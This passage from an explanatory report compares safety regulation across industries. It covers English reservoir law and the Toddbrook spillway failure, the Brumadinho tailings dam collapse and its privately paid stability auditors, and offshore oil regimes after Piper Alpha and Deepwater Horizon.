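One of the bills would also require a comprehensive safety evaluation every ten years and let the state act directly when a dam poses an imminent risk, according to EIN Presswire's *Representative Schuette hails passage of landmark dam safety reforms*, a press release from the bill's sponsor. The evaluations would address the main failure at Edenville if engineers examine the original construction as well as the dam's visible condition.

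### Britain's reservoir engineers

Britain has required experts to inspect its large reservoirs since 1930. The collapse of Dale Dyke Dam near Sheffield killed 244 people in 1864, but Parliament did not act until after two more disasters in 1925. A reservoir burst at Skelmorlie in Scotland and killed five people, and a dam failure above Dolgarrog in Wales killed 16.

The Reservoirs (Safety Provisions) Act 1930 covered reservoirs that held at least 5 million gallons, or about 23,000 cubic meters. A qualified engineer had to design each new reservoir and supervise its construction. The owner had to have every reservoir inspected at least once every ten years. The Reservoirs Act 1975 kept these requirements and added a second engineer to watch each reservoir between inspections. In England, a government minister appoints both kinds of engineer to panels for five years at a time, on the advice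 of the Institution of Civil Engineers.

The law now requires the following steps for a high-risk reservoir, meaning one that could endanger lives if its water escaped:

1. The owner chooses and pays an inspecting engineer from the relevant panel, who cannot be one of its employees.
2. The engineer inspects the reservoir and may require "measures in the interests of safety", each with a deadline.
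3. The owner carries out the measures, and a qualified engineer certifies that the work is complete.
4. If the owner misses the deadline, the Environment Agency, which enforces the law in England, can order the work. It can also do the work itself and charge the owner.
5. A supervising engineer, who may be an employee of the owner, visits at least once a year, reports on the reservoir's condition and can call for an early inspection.

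In Britain, an engineer decides what safety measures each dam needs, and the state can enforce them even though the law does not list them in advance. This makes British reservoir law less rigid than American mine law without leaving the owner to decide how safe the dam should be. The system depends heavily on the engineer noticing the important fault and demanding action soon enough.

### The near-failure at Toddbrook

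Toddbrook Reservoir lies just above the town of Whaley Bridge in Derbyshire. Its earth dam dates from 1840 and is 24 meters high. After a flood in 1964 damaged the original spillway, an inspecting engineer required more capacity, and the owner built a second spillway down the face of the embankment in 1969 and 1970. Its concrete slabs were only 15 centimeters thick, with almost no steel reinforcement and no drainage underneath.

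The Canal & River Trust, a charity, took over the reservoir in 2012. Its supervising engineer reported four times between 2015 and 2018 that plants were growing in the spillway, but the trust did not keep up the maintenance. He was relatively junior in the trust and typically looked after 25 of its reservoirs.

An inspecting engineer visited in November 2018 and asked the supervising engineer to have the joints and cracks sealed. He became more worried when he later studied the construction drawings and realized that fast-flowing water might damage the spillway. In his April 2019 report, he gave the trust 18 months to investigate. He did not describe the work as urgent or ask the trust to lower the water in the meantime.

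Heavy rain sent water down the spillway for many hours on July 31, 2019. The next morning a spillway slab collapsed into a large hole underneath it, and more collapsed during the day. About 800 tonnes of the embankment washed away. The authorities evacuated some 1,500 people from Whaley Bridge while crews lowered the reservoir and filled the hole with bags of stone. The dam held, but in a longer or heavier storm it might have collapsed at night without warning.

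Balmforth (2020), in *Toddbrook Reservoir Independent Review Report*, concluded that the spillway failed because of poor design, made worse by intermittent maintenance. In the most likely mechanism, fast water hits a small obstruction, such as the raised edge of a slab, and stops abruptly, which turns its motion into pressure. Water moving at 10 meters per second, for example, can produce as much pressure as a column of still water 5 meters high. That pressure forced large volumes of water through the cracks, and the water turned the earth below into slurry and carried it away.

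The storm was only about a 1-in-100-year event, far smaller than the flood the spillway was supposed to withstand. With well-maintained joints, the spillway might have survived this storm, but it would likely have failed in the probable maximum flood.

### Fifty years without checking the drawings

Toddbrook complied with reservoir law throughout. Engineers inspected it four times between the construction of the new spillway and 2018, but apparently none looked at the drawings. They tended to rely on earlier inspection reports instead. Even in 2018 the engineer could not examine the steep middle section up close without ropes.

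Canal & River Trust's *Toddbrook*, the owner's response to the inquiries, blamed "hidden design flaws". This is only partly fair. The drawings did not show how the builders had made the joints that ran down the slope, but they showed enough to worry the first inspector who read them. At Edenville, too, the dam's own records contained evidence of a serious weakness.

The binding deadline may have made the investigation seem less urgent. Trust managers told Balmforth that they did not consider it especially urgent because the engineer had allowed 18 months. They also said they could have acted immediately if someone had told them it was urgent, and the investigation would have taken only a few months. Lowering the reservoir by about 5 meters would probably have prevented the damage.

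Balmforth's second report, *Independent Reservoir Safety Review Report* (2021), examined the whole English system. The Environment Agency's core reservoir team had 12 officers for 2,095 large reservoirs, with help from nearly 50 trained enforcement officers around the country. They checked whether owners appointed engineers, submitted reports and finished required work on time. At least 97 percent of reservoirs complied, and the agency served 24 enforcement notices over two years. But it had neither the duty nor the power to assess the quality of inspections. Staff at the agency and the trust told Balmforth that compliance was not the same as safety.

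Balmforth read the latest inspection reports for ten reservoirs, eight of which he had picked at random. Some were thorough, but others did not address everything the law and official guidance required. Several engineers had checked whether a spillway was big enough without commenting on whether it was strong enough. Jim Gosden, a reservoir engineer, read 15 other reports and found that more than a third did not explicitly discuss how the dam might fail. Both samples are small, but they suggest the problem was wider than Toddbrook.

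One possible explanation is that owners choose inspectors through competitive bids and pay a fixed fee, which may limit the time an engineer can spend on each inspection. Balmforth found no evidence that engineers favored the owners who paid them. This is only weakly reassuring, because he judged the reports mainly by reading them, and in Gujarat the auditors' bias became clear only when other engineers repeated the measurements.

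He considered having the regulator appoint the engineers but rejected this because it would transfer some responsibility for safety from the owner to the state. The Gujarat experiment suggests that he may have dismissed the idea too easily, since a regulator can choose who inspects a dam without taking over the owner's duty to repair it. He did recommend giving the Environment Agency the power to check the quality of engineers' work at the owners' expense.

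Balmforth also noted that the general duty in the Health and Safety at Work Act applies to reservoir owners. An owner who arranges every inspection on time and completes every measure the engineer demands can still break the law by neglecting a risk it could reasonably have reduced. Many small owners were unaware of this. Some did little beyond what their engineers required and may have assumed that the inspections met all their obligations. Balmforth recommended that owners of high-risk reservoirs be required to write and follow their own safety management plans, which would add a management-system rule to the existing inspections.

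### Ninety years without a death

Balmforth reported in 2020 that no one in the United Kingdom had died because of a dam or reservoir failure since the 1930 act. Some statistical evidence suggests that this was more than luck. Britain had fatal failures in 1852, when Bilberry Dam failed, and in 1864 and 1925, which is three of the 80 years before the act. If fatal years had continued at that rate, the chance of 90 years without one would have been about 3 percent. This count leaves out other fatal failures in the nineteenth century, so the true chance was probably lower.

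It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the law. Engineers came to understand soil and floods far better over the same period, and some of the weakest dams had already failed. The British record also includes Northern Ireland, where neither act applied and the main safety provisions of a 2015 law were still not in force when Balmforth wrote. Northern Ireland has far fewer reservoirs, so its clean record is only slight evidence that the acts were unimportant.

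A comparison with the United States depends on which dams one counts. American dam failures have killed at least 140 people in the past 50 years, according to EGLE. The country has about 88,000 non-federal dams. At the same death rate per dam, failures at England's 2,095 large reservoirs would have killed about three people in 50 years. Since one failure can kill many people, 50 years without a death would not be surprising.

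However, many American dams would threaten nobody if they failed. The expected number of deaths in England rises to about 20 if the comparison includes only the 15,000 or so non-federal dams that FERC and the states classify as high-hazard. The British record then looks better than the American one, though still not by enough to rule out chance.

### International surveys of dam law

The World Bank has published two broad comparisons of dam safety law. *Regulatory Frameworks for Dam Safety* (2002), by Daniel Bradlow, Alessandro Palmieri and Salman Salman, covered 22 countries, and *Laying the Foundations* (2020), by Marcus Wishart and colleagues, covered 51. Both compared matters such as who regulates dams, who inspects them and what owners must do, but neither estimated whether dams fail less often under one type of law than another.

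Australian states make their own dam safety laws, but comparing the states is a poor test of whether regulation makes dams safer. New South Wales, Queensland, Victoria and Tasmania regulate dam safety, but as of 2020 South Australia and Western Australia had no dedicated law. Large public utilities own most of the major dams in those two states and follow national engineering guidelines voluntarily, so their dams may be safer than the lack of a law suggests. There are also too few major failures to compare, and states with a regulator are likely to record a larger share of their smaller incidents.

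## The Brumadinho tailings dam and its private certifiers

On January 25, 2019, a dam holding back mining waste collapsed near the town of Brumadinho in southeastern Brazil and killed at least 270 people. The dam belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest iron ore producers. Four months earlier, the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company hired by Vale, had declared the dam stable. The subsidiary's own calculations had already shown that the dam had very little margin against the kind of failure that followed.

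### A dam resting on its own waste

Iron mines grind ore to separate the metal and are left with a wet, fine-grained waste called tailings. The mine pumps the tailings behind a dam and raises the dam when the space fills. In the upstream method, builders place each new wall partly on top of the tailings. This saves a lot of material, but the tailings have to be strong enough to carry the wall. If they are loose and wet, they can liquefy, as the sand at Edenville did.

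The mining company Ferteco built Brumadinho's Dam I in 1975 and 1976 and later raised it six times. Vale bought the mine in 2001 and raised the dam four more times by 2013. The Câmara dos Deputados' *Resumo do Relatório CPIBruma* (2019), the summary of an inquiry by the lower house of Brazil's Congress, describes problems that predated the purchase. The first stages had no internal drainage, nobody had proper records of how Ferteco built them, and water was seeping through the embankment. In June 2016 a Vale director ordered the mine to stop adding tailings to the dam because of doubts about its stability, although it still had room for more.

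### How the stability declarations worked

Brazil rewrote its rules for mining dams in 2017, two years after a dam owned by Samarco, a joint venture of Vale and BHP, collapsed near Mariana and killed 19 people. Under the new rules, owners had to enter inspection results in a government database every two weeks and complete a deeper safety review every three years. Twice a year they had to file a stability declaration signed by both the owner and an outside auditor. A dam without a favorable declaration had to stop operating.

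The regulator, now called the National Mining Agency (ANM), used the declarations to help decide which dams to inspect first. Brazil's federal comptroller's office, the CGU, examined the system in 2021. Its *Relatório Final* points out that when an auditor signed a falsely favorable declaration, an inspection immediately became less likely. This reduced p, the chance of detection in the deterrence formula.

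### A safety factor of 1.09

Engineers express the stability of a slope as a ratio:

safety factor = strength available to resist sliding ÷ stress pushing the slope to slide.

At a factor of 1, the slope is on the point of failing. Nobody knows the exact strength of buried tailings, so engineers require a margin. Regulations and good practice set minimum factors between 1.1 and 1.6, depending on the situation. The critical situation at Dam I was a change in load too fast for water to drain out of the tailings. CGU found that the usual minimum for this situation, in Brazil and abroad, was 1.3, and that both Vale and TÜV SÜD had normally used it.

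With a safety factor of 1.3, tailings can be 23 percent weaker than engineers believe before the slope fails. TÜV SÜD calculated a factor of 1.09 for Dam I in 2018, which allows for an error of only 8 percent. In July 2016 the engineering firm Geoconsultoria had calculated an even lower factor, 1.0, for one cross-section of the dam. The firm also warned that year that engineers cannot determine a safety factor to the second decimal place.

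TÜV SÜD passed the dam by adopting a minimum safety factor of 1.05. The Brazilian technical standard left the minimum for liquefaction to the auditor, as CGU's investigators conceded. The firm cited an academic paper to defend its choice, but a geologist who read the paper told police that it set no minimum. An engineer at Potamos, a consulting firm that had worked on the dam with TÜV SÜD, testified that he had searched widely and found no precedent for 1.05. He said that when he phoned the TÜV SÜD engineer to complain, the engineer replied that he had to lower the minimum or the dam would not pass.

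The American steamboat act of 1838 had a similar gap. It required a "competent number" of skilled engineers on each boat but didn't say how many. Such a gap is more dangerous when the owner pays the person who decides what the rule requires.

### Pressure on the auditors

TÜV SÜD was doing other work for Vale while it audited the dam. In an internal email, one employee used the English word "blackmail" to describe Vale's use of another contract as leverage. A second employee asked whether Vale would bring in a new company every time a dam failed the test, until it got the result it wanted. Vale had replaced another consultant, Tractebel, with TÜV SÜD for the June 2018 declaration. A former Vale director told a Senate inquiry that TÜV SÜD's double role could be a conflict of interest.

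The conflict was older than TÜV SÜD's contract. Geoconsultoria had designed the dam's last two raisings and then audited the dam in 2016.

TÜV SÜD denies giving in to pressure. It says its departments were independent, the emails were ordinary technical discussion, and companies often change auditors. It also notes that it used more cautious assumptions than earlier auditors and so calculated a lower safety factor. CGU's investigators accepted that the assumptions were cautious, and the point is fair, since a firm that only wanted to please Vale could have repeated the factor of 1.3 that Tractebel reported for the same period.

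The pressure seems to have affected the minimum safety factor that TÜV SÜD accepted rather than the calculation. This makes Brumadinho harder to prevent than the false pollution readings in Gujarat, because an engineer who repeated TÜV SÜD's work might have confirmed the calculated factor of 1.09. A regulator would also have had to set the minimum itself or check the auditor's reasons for choosing one.

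### The certificates of June and September 2018

On June 11, 2018, a problem arose while workers were installing deep horizontal drains in Dam I, and Vale took three days to bring it under control. TÜV SÜD issued its first favorable declaration on June 13, before the problem was under control, and its second on September 26.

Neither company told the regulator about the incident with the drains. TÜV SÜD argues it did no lasting harm, while the ANM later said it deserved the highest severity score. Whichever is right, owners have to report precursor events so that the regulator can judge for itself how serious they are.

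TÜV SÜD also gave Vale 17 safety recommendations and complains that Vale failed to carry out many of them. CGU replied that the auditor should have withheld its signature until Vale had done the work. This seems right, because a Brazilian auditor, unlike an English reservoir engineer, could not set deadlines that the state would enforce. By signing, TÜV SÜD lost its best means of making Vale act.

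### The collapse and the death toll

The dam gave way at 12:28 p.m., when many workers were at lunch. Vale's offices and canteen stood about a kilometer below the dam, directly in the path of the mud, which reached about 80 kilometers per hour. The warning sirens did not sound until two days later, when the water rose behind a neighboring dam and about 24,000 residents had to leave their homes.

Federal labor inspectors counted 270 deaths, including people still missing (Superintendência Regional do Trabalho em Minas Gerais, *Relatório de Análise de Acidente de Trabalho*, 2019). Of these, 248 worked at the mine as Vale employees, interns or contractors. Ten worked elsewhere, nine of them at a guesthouse that the mud destroyed. The other 12 were mostly local residents and guests.

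Many sources, including the victims' families, give a total of 272 because they also count the unborn babies of two pregnant women. As of May 2026, searchers had still not found two of the victims, according to Estado de Minas' *Brumadinho* (2026).

### What the regulator knew

The ANM classified Dam I as low risk, although it recognized that a collapse would do great damage. It based these ratings largely on information from the owners. In November 2019 the agency accused Vale of withholding data, including the incident with the drains, and said that accurate reports would have allowed it to order emergency measures.

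Vale's secrecy explains only part of the agency's inaction. According to the Câmara dos Deputados inquiry, the regulator received both Tractebel's report, with a safety factor of 1.3, and TÜV SÜD's report on the same dam, with 1.09. The second figure was well below the usual minimum, and an engineer who compared the reports would have had good reason to ask questions.

The agency had few people to make such comparisons. At the time of the collapse, it had about 35 dam inspectors for nearly 800 mining dams, or roughly 23 each. The favorable declaration and the low-risk rating gave them little reason to start with Dam I. More visits might not have helped much unless the inspectors also had time to read the calculations.

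### Whether anyone could have foreseen the collapse

TÜV SÜD maintains that the dam was stable when the company issued the declarations. It adds that officials inspected the dam in November 2018 and found no safety problems. A broader defense is that nobody could have foreseen the liquefaction by looking at the dam.

This is probably true as a claim about visual inspection. Vale's lawyers commissioned a panel of experts, led by the engineer Peter Robertson, which reported in December 2019 that the dam had shown no apparent signs of distress. The dam's monitoring instruments had not detected any large movement before the collapse.

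But besides looking at the dam, TÜV SÜD had calculated its safety factor, and the result revealed the danger. The argument that the dam was stable at the time is also weak, because any dam that is still standing has a true safety factor of at least 1. Engineers require a higher factor because their estimates may be wrong and conditions may get worse.

Nobody could have predicted the date of the collapse, and experts still disagree about the trigger. Robertson's panel attributed it to slow deformation inside the dam, combined with a loss of strength after heavy rain. In a 2021 study, engineers in Barcelona attributed it to drilling on the dam that day. If one borehole could destroy the dam, its safety margin was far too small.

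The low safety factor was therefore enough to justify action, although some of the possible repairs were risky. Installing drains could disturb the tailings, and digging them out would have taken years. TÜV SÜD argues that no remedy would have worked in time. But Vale could have moved its offices and canteen without touching the dam, and it had about eight months to do so after the auditors discussed their results in May 2018. Vale also had a study that modeled a collapse and estimated the cost of the consequences.

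It is less certain that an unfavorable declaration would have saved these people. After such a declaration, the rules required the owner to close the dam and take additional safety measures, but TÜV SÜD says they did not require an evacuation. Closure alone would have achieved little, because Dam I had received no tailings since 2016 and the danger came from the waste already there. Edenville had the same problem, because the lake was still behind the dam after it lost its license. An unfavorable declaration would at least have alerted the regulator, which could then have demanded further measures.

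The comptroller's investigators deliberately did not decide whether the certificates contributed to the collapse. State prosecutors went further, concluding that people who knew how serious the situation was had not told the authorities, activated the emergency plan or evacuated the area below the dam (quoted in CGU's *Parecer Conjur 377/2022*, 2022). On this evidence, the main failure at Brumadinho was that people did not act on a danger their own engineers had measured.

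### Brazil's rules since 2019

In February 2019 the ANM banned upstream dams and ordered owners to eliminate the existing ones by 2021. Within months it postponed the deadline for the largest dams to 2027. A 2020 federal law confirmed the ban and set a deadline of February 2022, but let the agency grant extensions where meeting it was technically impossible. Minas Gerais, the state that includes Brumadinho, had set the same deadline in its own law. Most owners there missed it and negotiated new dates with prosecutors. Vale's schedule now runs until 2035.

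These delays are partly justified, since removing a weak dam too quickly could make it collapse. But some upstream dams will still be standing about 16 years after the ban.

The agency also set a minimum safety factor of 1.3 for the condition in which TÜV SÜD had accepted 1.05. Its database now automatically triggers a shutdown if a dam's owner fails to file a favorable declaration on time. More than 50 dams had to stop operating after the March 2019 deadline, the first since the disaster. The dams had probably changed little physically since the previous declarations six months earlier, so it seems likely that auditors had become stricter.

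The ANM has recruited more dam specialists and advertised 40 posts in 2021. But it still depends on dam owners for most of its data, and the owners still choose and pay the auditors who sign the declarations. The new minimum prevents auditors from lowering the pass mark, but they can still choose a higher estimate of the tailings' strength. If an engineer raises that estimate by 20 percent, a safety factor of 1.09 becomes 1.31 and the dam passes. To prevent this, independent engineers would have to review the test data and assumptions.

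### Fines and compensation in Brazil

In August 2022 the comptroller's office fined Vale R$86.3 million for giving the regulator misleading information about Dam I. The Superior Court of Justice later upheld the fine unanimously, Brasil de Fato reported. Vale paid the fine, which SteelOrbis' *Vale pays fine for misinformation about safety of collapsed waste dam* puts at $17.6 million. Vale said the fine was the legal minimum, 0.1 percent of its 2019 gross revenue.

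TÜV SÜD's fine was far smaller. The comptroller's investigators had recommended fines of R$364,210 for the Brazilian subsidiary and R$22.4 million for a German company in the group. Mercado&Consumo reported that the office's lawyers then cleared the German company and blamed only the subsidiary. This reduced the total to R$18,000 (less than $4,000), which the firm said it would appeal. A penalty of this size cannot outweigh the value of keeping a client like Vale, so any deterrent has to come from civil claims and criminal trials.

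Vale faces much larger costs from a 2021 settlement with the state and prosecutors, worth about R$37.7 billion. In January 2026 it said it had carried out 81 percent of the agreement, according to Portal do Holanda's *Após 7 anos, Justiça inicia audiências sobre a tragédia de Brumadinho* (2026). But people affected say most of them have not received individual compensation, and Vale was still fighting those payments in court in early 2026. In July the attorney general asked the Supreme Court to overturn rulings that require Vale to keep paying emergency aid, according to Brasil de Fato's *Julgamento no STF pode acabar com o auxílio aos atingidos pelo rompimento* (2026).

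### Criminal trials and the Munich lawsuit

Nobody had been convicted over Brumadinho by January 2026, seven years after the collapse. Hearings began on February 23 against Vale, TÜV SÜD and 15 people who had worked for them. The charges include 272 homicides. The court has scheduled 76 sessions, the last in May 2027, according to Correio Braziliense's *Tragédia de Brumadinho* (2026). The judge can then decide whether to send the case to a jury.

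Even this timetable is uncertain. Costa (2026), in *Brumadinho*, reported in June that engineers among the defendants had asked the Superior Court of Justice to end the case, relying on the 2021 study of the trigger. Meanwhile, the courts had reopened the case against Vale's former president. Such trials can take many years. The first criminal convictions over the Mariana dam collapse came in September 2026, almost 11 years after the disaster, when a court convicted Samarco and three former managers, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Justiça condena Samarco e três ex-gerentes por tragédia em Mariana (MG)* (2026).

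In Munich, 1,456 relatives and survivors, along with two Brazilian towns, are suing TÜV SÜD for more than €600 million. The court, which is applying Brazilian law, began three days of hearings on December 2, 2026, with engineers who had worked on the certification, according to Último Segundo's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026). The plaintiffs' lawyer says that Brazilian staff had doubts about the dam and showed a German engineer a presentation on its stability in May 2018, before the firm decided to certify it. One of the Brazilian engineers testified that he had not discussed technical questions with the German, according to dpa's *270 Tote bei Dammbruch in Brasilien*. TÜV SÜD says its parent company had no part in issuing the declarations and denies any legal responsibility for the collapse.

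Munich prosecutors have been investigating possible crimes by German staff since October 2019, but they may run out of time to bring a case. German journalists found that the prosecutors did not collect evidence at TÜV SÜD's headquarters until 2024, according to Folhapress' *Ação civil na Alemanha contra empresa ligada a Brumadinho tem novas audiências* (2026). The prosecutors blame the complexity of the case and the difficulty of obtaining and translating Brazilian documents.

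The civil court also plans to have a professor of geotechnical engineering assess whether a safety factor of 1.09 was enough to certify the dam. It is expected to rule in 2027.

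## Offshore oil in the North Sea and the Gulf of Mexico

Workers on a large offshore platform handle oil and gas under high pressure near where they sleep, often many miles from land, so one leak can endanger everyone on board. Offshore oil is the industry most often cited as a case where broad rules work better than detailed ones. After disasters in the 1980s, Britain and Norway replaced much of their detailed offshore law and made each operator work out how to control its own risks. The United States kept hundreds of detailed rules, and in 2010 it had the largest marine oil spill in history.

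### A missing valve on Piper Alpha

Occidental Petroleum operated the Piper Alpha platform about 120 miles northeast of Aberdeen. On the evening of July 6, 1988, one of two pumps that handled condensate, a flammable liquid that forms from natural gas, stopped working. The night shift tried to start the other pump, which was out of service for maintenance. They did not know that its pressure safety valve had been removed and that the cover fitted in its place was not leak-tight. Condensate most likely leaked from the cover and exploded.

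A permit-to-work system should have prevented this. It requires a written permit from a central point on the platform for any work on equipment, so staff can find out what is under repair before they start a machine. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, found that the system's failure that night was not an isolated mistake. Vielvoye (1990) reported Cullen's conclusion that Occidental had not trained people adequately to use permits, and that its managers took the absence of complaints as a sign that all was well. Poor communication between shifts had already drawn criticism after a worker died in September 1987.

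The first explosion on Piper Alpha cut the main power and disabled the control room. The fire pumps did not start automatically because the crew kept them on manual control while divers were working, despite a recommendation to change this practice. Even if the pumps had started, scale would have blocked many of the sprinkler heads. Oil and gas pipelines then ruptured one by one, and the flames reached about 200 meters, according to Loss Prevention Bulletin. Many men stayed in the living quarters, and nobody systematically led them out. The disaster killed 167 people. Most of the 61 survivors climbed down ropes or hoses or jumped into the sea.

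Occidental's managers had received warnings about the danger. The Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned* describes earlier reports which said that such a fire would be "almost impossible to fight".

### An inspection one month before the fire

The Department of Energy had inspected Piper Alpha in June 1987 and again in June 1988, the month before the fire. The energy secretary told Parliament that these inspections had revealed some deficiencies (Hansard 1990). But Cullen found that they had missed several obvious ones, and called the inspections "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety".

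Lord Cullen, who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, blamed the weak inspections on a persistent shortage of inspectors and poor guidance. He also doubted that this type of inspection, in which inspectors sampled parts of a platform to judge the whole, could work. An inspector can confirm that a valve is in place today, but the leak on Piper Alpha began after one shift failed to tell the next that a valve was missing. More inspectors doing the same checks might not have helped much, because to find that weakness an inspector would have had to compare permits with the work under way and watch a handover.

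### Lord Cullen's two remedies

Cullen made 106 recommendations in November 1990, and the government accepted them all. The most important was that every installation should have a safety case. He also wanted the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) to take over offshore safety from the Department of Energy. Energy Voice notes that some people saw a conflict of interest in the department overseeing both production and safety.

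Cullen thought that many of the existing rules imposed particular solutions, lagged behind technology and encouraged companies to put compliance ahead of safety. He still wanted detailed rules in some areas, such as a requirement that lifeboats have room for 150 percent of the people on board. He also wanted a specialist inspectorate with a strong position inside HSE, so he was not proposing to leave safety to the companies.

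### How a safety case works

The new regulations took effect in 1993, and existing installations had until November 1995 to get a safety case accepted. The National Academies committee described how the system worked in the mid-2010s:

1. The operator describes the installation, identifies everything that could cause a major accident, and assesses the risks. It then chooses precautions that reduce them as far as is reasonably practicable. It must consult the workers' safety representatives but does not have to accept their proposals.
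2. The operator sends the safety case, usually several hundred pages long, to HSE. Specialists in fields from well engineering to emergency planning question its arguments and ask for more evidence. HSE bills the operator for their time.
3. HSE accepts the case or withholds acceptance. Operating without an accepted safety case is illegal.
4. The operator must do what the document promises. Failing to do so breaks the law even if nobody gets hurt.
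5. Teams of specialists visit the installation, typically for two or three days and with advance notice. They rate its compliance and return more often to those with poor ratings.
6. The operator reviews the whole case every five years, and also after a significant change such as a new owner.

Suppose an operator is deciding whether to build a fire wall on a platform where 100 workers each face a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of dying in a fire. The operator should expect two deaths over 20 years, and a wall that halves the risk would save one life. If the operator values that at £2 million and the wall costs £3 million, the cost exceeds the benefit, but not grossly, so the law would probably require the wall. If the operator had estimated the risk at 1 in 10,000, the same wall would save only a tenth of a life, worth £200,000. The wall would then cost 15 times the benefit, and the operator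 could argue against building it.

The regulator's specialists therefore have to question the operator's estimates as well as its arithmetic, just as someone needed to question the minimum safety factor at Brumadinho. They did so in the first round of safety cases. The Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reports that by March 1995 they had raised 13 problems that operators had to solve before acceptance and 575 more that might have prevented it. In a sample of the agency's queries, about 45 percent concerned engineering, 40 percent risk analysis and only 15 percent management systems, although Cullen had traced Piper Alpha largely to poor management.

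### Are safety cases just paperwork?

Some people in the industry complained that the new system had produced a great deal of paperwork without making anyone safer. One company objected to writing separate safety cases for installations of identical design. Companies often hired outside consultants to do the risk calculations, which were hard for workers to follow. Some workers knew too little about the safety cases to be guided by them. In a survey of 1,102 offshore workers, more than one in five thought that HSE wrote the safety cases. Among safety representatives, 19 percent did not know that managers had to consult them.

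The Health and Safety Executive replied that companies examined their hazards more thoroughly because they knew that specialists would question the result. It also pointed to physical changes, such as new equipment and better fire protection for escape routes. In 13 safety cases with enough data, the planned improvements would cut expected deaths by about 70 percent, from 4 a year to 1.19. Companies had spent £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion on complying by the end of 1995.

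The 70 percent figure is weak evidence, because it comes from the risk estimates in the safety cases themselves. Those estimates are hard to check against experience, since major accidents are rare. Three old platforms accounted for 82 percent of the improvement, and HSE acknowledged that other influences contributed. Of 21 companies surveyed, nine said that the regulations had directly affected how they managed safety, while most of the others gave more credit to Cullen's report.

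The reply is most convincing for the first round of safety cases, when specialists made operators improve old platforms. It depends on the British regulator continuing to check that platforms match what operators have written about them, which the Norwegian regulator did not always do.

### Norway's reliance on dialogue

Norway changed its approach before Britain did. After the *Alexander L. Kielland* rig capsized in 1980, killing 123 people, the government moved from detailed rules to broad goals. Under one rule, a platform's gas release system must stop a dangerous situation from escalating and must not seriously harm people or equipment. The operator decides how to achieve this, but official guidelines name industry standards it can follow. Like Britain's regime, Norway's relies mainly on management-system rules, although people often call it outcome-based.

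An operator needs the regulator's consent before it starts drilling or opens a new facility. Its application must include its risk analyses and a statement from the employees' elected representatives. Workers were skeptical at first because they could read a detailed rule but feared they could not judge a company's risk plan. The regulator, then called the Petroleum Safety Authority, set up a permanent forum where companies, unions and officials discuss safety.

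The agency's officials were reluctant even to use the word "inspection". They placed teams of specialists in operators' onshore control rooms to check that each company was keeping its promises and to give engineering advice. A former official said that the agency had to retrain its staff and hire many technical experts for this work.

### The Auditor General's criticism

*The Office of the Auditor General's investigation of the PSA's follow-up* (2019) concluded that Norway's regulator, the PSA, had trusted companies too much. The investigation covered four cases, mainly from 2013 to 2017.

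The most worrying case was Goliat, a platform in the Barents Sea run by the Italian company Eni. The regulator repeatedly found that Eni was not properly controlling equipment that could ignite leaking gas. It still let Eni start up the platform in January 2016, on condition that the company finish the safety work, but did not check that it had. Equinor, Eni's partner, reviewed the platform and found that much remained to be done, but the regulator never asked for the report. Eni claimed to have fixed serious faults when it had not.

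The regulator stopped production at Goliat in autumn 2017, after the platform had been in service for about a year and a half and somebody had reported concerns about its electrical system. The Barents Observer counted ten gas leaks among the 57 safety incidents reported there since 2015, so gas had at times escaped on a platform with poorly controlled ignition sources.

The regulator knew about recurring gas leaks and a large maintenance backlog at Mongstad, an onshore plant operated by Equinor. In 2016 it audited the company's maintenance system without checking the plant itself, and a serious gas leak followed later that year. This is good evidence for the objection that audits check paperwork rather than equipment, because the audit missed faults in the equipment.

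In the period the auditors examined, the regulator never fined a company and suspended operations only once. It relied on orders instead. Equinor was ordered to learn from its serious incidents, but it had five between 2004 and 2016 with many of the same underlying causes. In terms of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, the regulator seldom moved up to tougher sanctions, even when persuasion failed.

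Norway's labor minister replied that the four cases were unusually demanding and did not represent the regulator's work as a whole. The auditors had chosen sites that needed close attention. But they pointed out that the regulator had watched these sites more closely than usual, which makes the minister's defense less reassuring. They also said that the regulator generally followed up incidents well and that no major accident had occurred in its area of responsibility since 1985.

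The director general of the agency now called Havtil conceded that the criticism about unused powers could be correct in some cases, according to the agency's *Report from the Auditor General call for stricter supervision*. A union leader quoted in its *Unions react to audit* said the regulator had already become firmer. Havtil later found neglected maintenance at Equinor's Norne field. Because of these faults and earlier ones, it asked the company to consider limiting activity there, Offshore reported.

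### Deepwater Horizon and the American rules

On April 20, 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon rig lost control of a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. The resulting explosion killed 11 workers, and the well released about 5 million barrels of oil.

Drillers use heavy fluid to keep oil and gas out of an unfinished well, and cement to seal it. The crew was preparing to leave the well and had begun to replace the heavy fluid with lighter seawater. The cement did not hold, and the crew misread a pressure test that should have revealed this. The blowout preventer, a stack of large valves on the seabed, also failed to seal the well. A national commission found that federal rules did not require the test or explain how to carry it out.

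The rules covered other things in great detail, such as how to cement the steel lining of a well and the colors of signs warning of poisonous gas, which had to have black letters on bright yellow. The commission concluded that hundreds of pages of such requirements could not deal adequately with the risks of new deepwater technology.

The agency in charge, the Minerals Management Service, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected royalties from them and regulated their safety. An Interior Department review in September 2010 found that the agency had 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf, and that almost half of the inspectors surveyed felt they had too little training.

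The agency had recognized some of the weaknesses in its rules. After studying accident and inspection records, it concluded that the rules did not ensure good communication between operators and contractors or systematic hazard analysis. In 2006 it proposed a management-system rule to fill these gaps, but the government did not issue the rule until six months after the explosion.

### Three agencies and a management-system rule

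After the spill, the Interior Department split the agency into three. One office collected royalties, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management sold leases, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) enforced safety rules. The government doubled BSEE's budget and authorized more inspectors, but BSEE had trouble recruiting them because oil companies paid much more.

The new rule required operators to analyze hazards, write safe procedures, train staff and investigate incidents. Unlike a British operator, an American one did not need the regulator to accept a full safety case for each installation. At first, operators could audit themselves, and BSEE found that many adopted standard programs and cared more about the documents than about using them. BSEE then required outside audits but could not accredit the auditors itself, so it gave that job to a center run by the American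 Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association. This arrangement creates a conflict of interest like the ones in Gujarat and Brazil.

BSEE's own inspectors mostly continued to check compliance with detailed rules. They arrived by helicopter, worked through a list of possible violations and usually left after a few hours. The agency had not required many of them to have the deeper knowledge of offshore work needed to judge a management system.

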